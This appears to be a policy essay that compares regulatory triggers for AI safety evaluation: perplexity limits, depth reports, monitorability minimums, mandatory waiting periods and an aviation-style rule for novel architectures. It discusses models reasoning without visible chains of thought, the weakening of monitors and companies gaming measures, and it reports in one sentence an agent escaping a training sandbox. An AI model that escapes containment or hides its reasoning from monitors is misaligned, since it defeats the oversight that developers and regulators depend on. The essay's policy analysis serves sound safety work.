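OpenAI has proposed limits on capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

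Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They don't say where the limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

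For a text of N tokens, the usual measure is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})]

Lower log-perplexity is better. A value of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. According to a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Models would take about 11 months to cross that range at the old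 rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

The measure's main advantage is that a developer can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning turns the base model into a finished product. It may also give some warning of monitoring problems. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models whose base versions predict text better can also do more without writing out their reasoning. Monitoring could therefore get harder even without a change in architecture.

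Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but objects to using perplexity as the sole limit because it doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal scores for predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that text-prediction scores also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A perplexity trigger could have missed the arrival of reasoning models, one of the largest changes in how models work.

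Kaplan also argues that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could easily game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never uses the letter "Z". It could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, because it would give almost no probability to words containing that letter. They still think perplexity limits would be useful as part of a wider set of rules. That seems right for slowing frontier development, but perplexity is a poor way to detect a new design.

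### Why perplexity may not compare across designs

Log-perplexity can be hard to compare even between two ordinary transformers, because the formula divides by the number of tokens and developers split text differently. Suppose two models each assign a passage a total log-probability of −120. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their log-perplexities are 120 / 130 = 0.92 and 120 / 180 = 0.67. The second model would appear to have passed Pachocki's range, although both predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would have this problem because they use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

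*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* tested 19 models and found that differences in tokenization could change perplexity by up to 21.6 percent. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove much of the problem. But companies would also have to use the same test text, and OpenAI's comes from its private code. If the text were public, it could end up in training data and make a model's score look too good.

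The formula also assumes that a model predicts tokens from left to right. A masked diffusion model usually gives only a bound on the probability of a text, which makes its perplexity look worse than it is. The error that Ivanov and colleagues measured is about 0.146 on the logarithmic scale, almost as much as OpenAI's models now improve in a year. The error would be different for a large model tested on code, but it could determine whether a model is found to cross a limit. It would also favour the developer by making the model seem further from the limit than it is.

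An exact score still depends on how the diffusion model fills in its answer, since filling in several tokens at once usually makes its predictions worse. A looped model's score can also depend on the number of loops. A developer could measure perplexity with two loops and sell the model with eight, so any limit would have to apply to the model's best score across all the settings the developer plans to use.

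Another problem is that a rule based only on base models would miss conversions. If a company turns a finished autoregressive model into a diffusion model, the base model doesn't change, so its perplexity stays the same.

### Mandatory assessments and a waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to put much of this into law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this wait as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over developing their successors.

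A 60-day wait includes at least 40 business days, twice what the EU Code treats as enough for most outside evaluations. That would give evaluators time to adapt their tests to an unfamiliar design and repeat any that failed.

However, a redesigned model that was no more capable than its predecessor wouldn't trigger the wait. The wait also restricts a company's use of a model in its own research, but doesn't necessarily delay the model's release to customers. The mandatory assessments could cover a redesign better if the law required each one to list every change to the architecture and generation scheme, along with the earlier test results the developer still relies on. Embedded evaluators could compare that list with the model's code.

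Delay puts companies at a disadvantage. In September, an OpenAI agent got out of a training sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. According to Constantin, the company says it then paused training and testing of its strongest models, at "a real competitive cost". A shared rule reduces the disadvantage because competitors face the same wait. A 60-day wait for every design change would still be excessive, since many changes affect only a few tests.

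### A precedent from aviation

US aviation regulators have long had a rule for designs that their standards don't anticipate. Under section 21.16 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prescribes special conditions when its existing standards for an aircraft, engine or propeller are inadequate or inappropriate because of a "novel or unusual design feature". The special conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary regulations.

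The FAA issues special conditions only when it finds that a novel feature makes its existing standards inadequate. The special conditions cover that feature, and the ordinary standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft. This approach would suit AI well, because a regulator could require new tests only where the old ones no longer worked, without keeping a list of suspicious architectures that would soon go out of date.

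A similar rule for AI would first need ordinary standards to compare the special ones with. Aviation has detailed standards, but NIST acknowledges that standards for AI evaluation are only starting to emerge. Until they exist, a regulator could use the previous model as the baseline and require a redesigned model to refuse harmful requests and reveal misbehaviour about as well as its predecessor.

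The regulator would also need to see a design before release and have the power to require tests. The FAA has this access and power because aircraft makers need its approval for their designs. The EU's AI Office comes closest for AI, because developers who have signed the Code must describe how a model's architecture differs from those of their other models. Its staff would have only weeks to recognise that a test no longer worked, whereas aircraft certification usually takes years.

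Special conditions can also be inadequate. The FAA set them for the lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787, then grounded the aircraft in January 2013 after two of the batteries failed. A rule for AI would therefore need incident reporting after release and a regulator able to revise the conditions in response.

### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | When it fires | Information needed | Who can verify it | What it misses | Gaming and false alarms |
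|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth report | Before training, if planned depth is far above that of the last reviewed model | Layers, loops, shared caches and anything passed between steps | Outside evaluators, through code or staff interviews | Diffusion models that pass only tokens between steps; reasoning that training makes unreadable | Repeated small increases; harmless operations that add depth, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
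| Monitorability minimum | After training, before release | Raw reasoning, actions and any drafts | Outside testers with access to all of these | Misbehaviour that the tests don't cover; refusal tests that no longer work | Weak attempts to make the model evade monitors; training its reasoning to look good; harmless but unusual text |
| Perplexity limit | When pretraining ends | Test text, tokenization, and the number of loops or sampling method | Anyone with the base model and the test text | Reinforcement learning; later conversion; redesigns with similar scores | Handicapping the model on ordinary text; differences in tokenization |
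| Amodei's waiting period | When a model is much stronger than earlier ones | Capability results at the highest settings | Government, outside testers and embedded evaluators | Redesigns with similar capability | Testing half-heartedly; delaying a strong model that is easy to monitor |
| Rule for novel designs | Before release, if existing tests don't suit the design | Architecture, generation scheme and the earlier results the developer relies on | A regulator or embedded evaluators | Familiar designs that become dangerous | Calling a major change routine; treating every small change as novel |

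All five triggers require someone outside the company to see more than the finished product. Only the depth report and the rule for novel designs respond directly to a change in how a model works, and they can give different results.

### Three designs, five triggers

**A transformer looped twice.** If a developer runs every layer of its 60-layer transformer twice, depth doubles, so a depth trigger with a limit of 1.5 times fires before training. If the previous model was instead an ordinary 120-layer transformer of the same width, depth hasn't changed and the trigger doesn't fire. That is sensible for hidden reasoning, but any probes of the model's internal states would still need retraining, which the rule for novel designs would cover.

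The other triggers depend on the looped model's results. The perplexity limit and the waiting period apply only if the model performs well enough, and it may well pass a monitorability minimum. After a depth alert, the developer should repeat the monitorability tests at each loop setting and measure what the model can do without a chain of thought. Tests that score refusals in finished answers would mostly carry over, though the developer should repeat some at each setting. A harmless efficiency gain would then require only a modest amount of testing.

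If a diffusion version of a tested model passes vectors between steps, as DiffusionGemma does, Redwood Research's stricter rule gives it a much greater depth, which triggers a fresh evaluation. Engels and colleagues later found that people could largely read DiffusionGemma's vectors, so the trigger would have overstated the danger. It would still have been worthwhile, because nobody could have known the vectors were readable without an audit. A version like LLaDA, which passes only tokens and blanks, wouldn't meet the depth trigger.

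That omission matters because diffusion may require changes to streaming filters, adversarial prompts and scores for whole answers. The converted model could also match its predecessor's benchmark scores and meet a monitorability minimum, as DiffusionGemma plausibly would have done. Only the rule for novel designs reliably triggers a fresh evaluation in this case. The rule should require attacks suited to diffusion, tests with different answer lengths and numbers of steps, and a direct comparison with the original model.

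**A hybrid with unchanged output.** Suppose the developer replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with linear attention, and the model still writes one token at a time. Depth might rise slightly, or enough to need an explanation if the layers are like Kimi K3's. The developer can fairly compare the new model's perplexity with the old one's if the tokenization and test text are the same. Hybrids are now common, so this design is hardly novel, and most existing tests still work. The developer should check that the model follows safety instructions placed early in long documents, and keep the other evaluation results unless the depth figure or the new test shows a problem. A full reassessment would waste time and discourage a useful efficiency gain.

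The best first trigger is therefore any material change in what passes between a model's layers or steps, or in how it produces its output. Such a change should prompt a short review of which old tests and safeguards still work. Suitable software can calculate depth in seconds, and a developer that knows its own safety argument could probably finish the rest of the review in a few days. Full testing would follow only where an old test no longer worked, depth rose sharply or the new results were worse. A model would still have to meet a minimum standard of monitorability before release, because even one that passed the first review could be hard to monitor.
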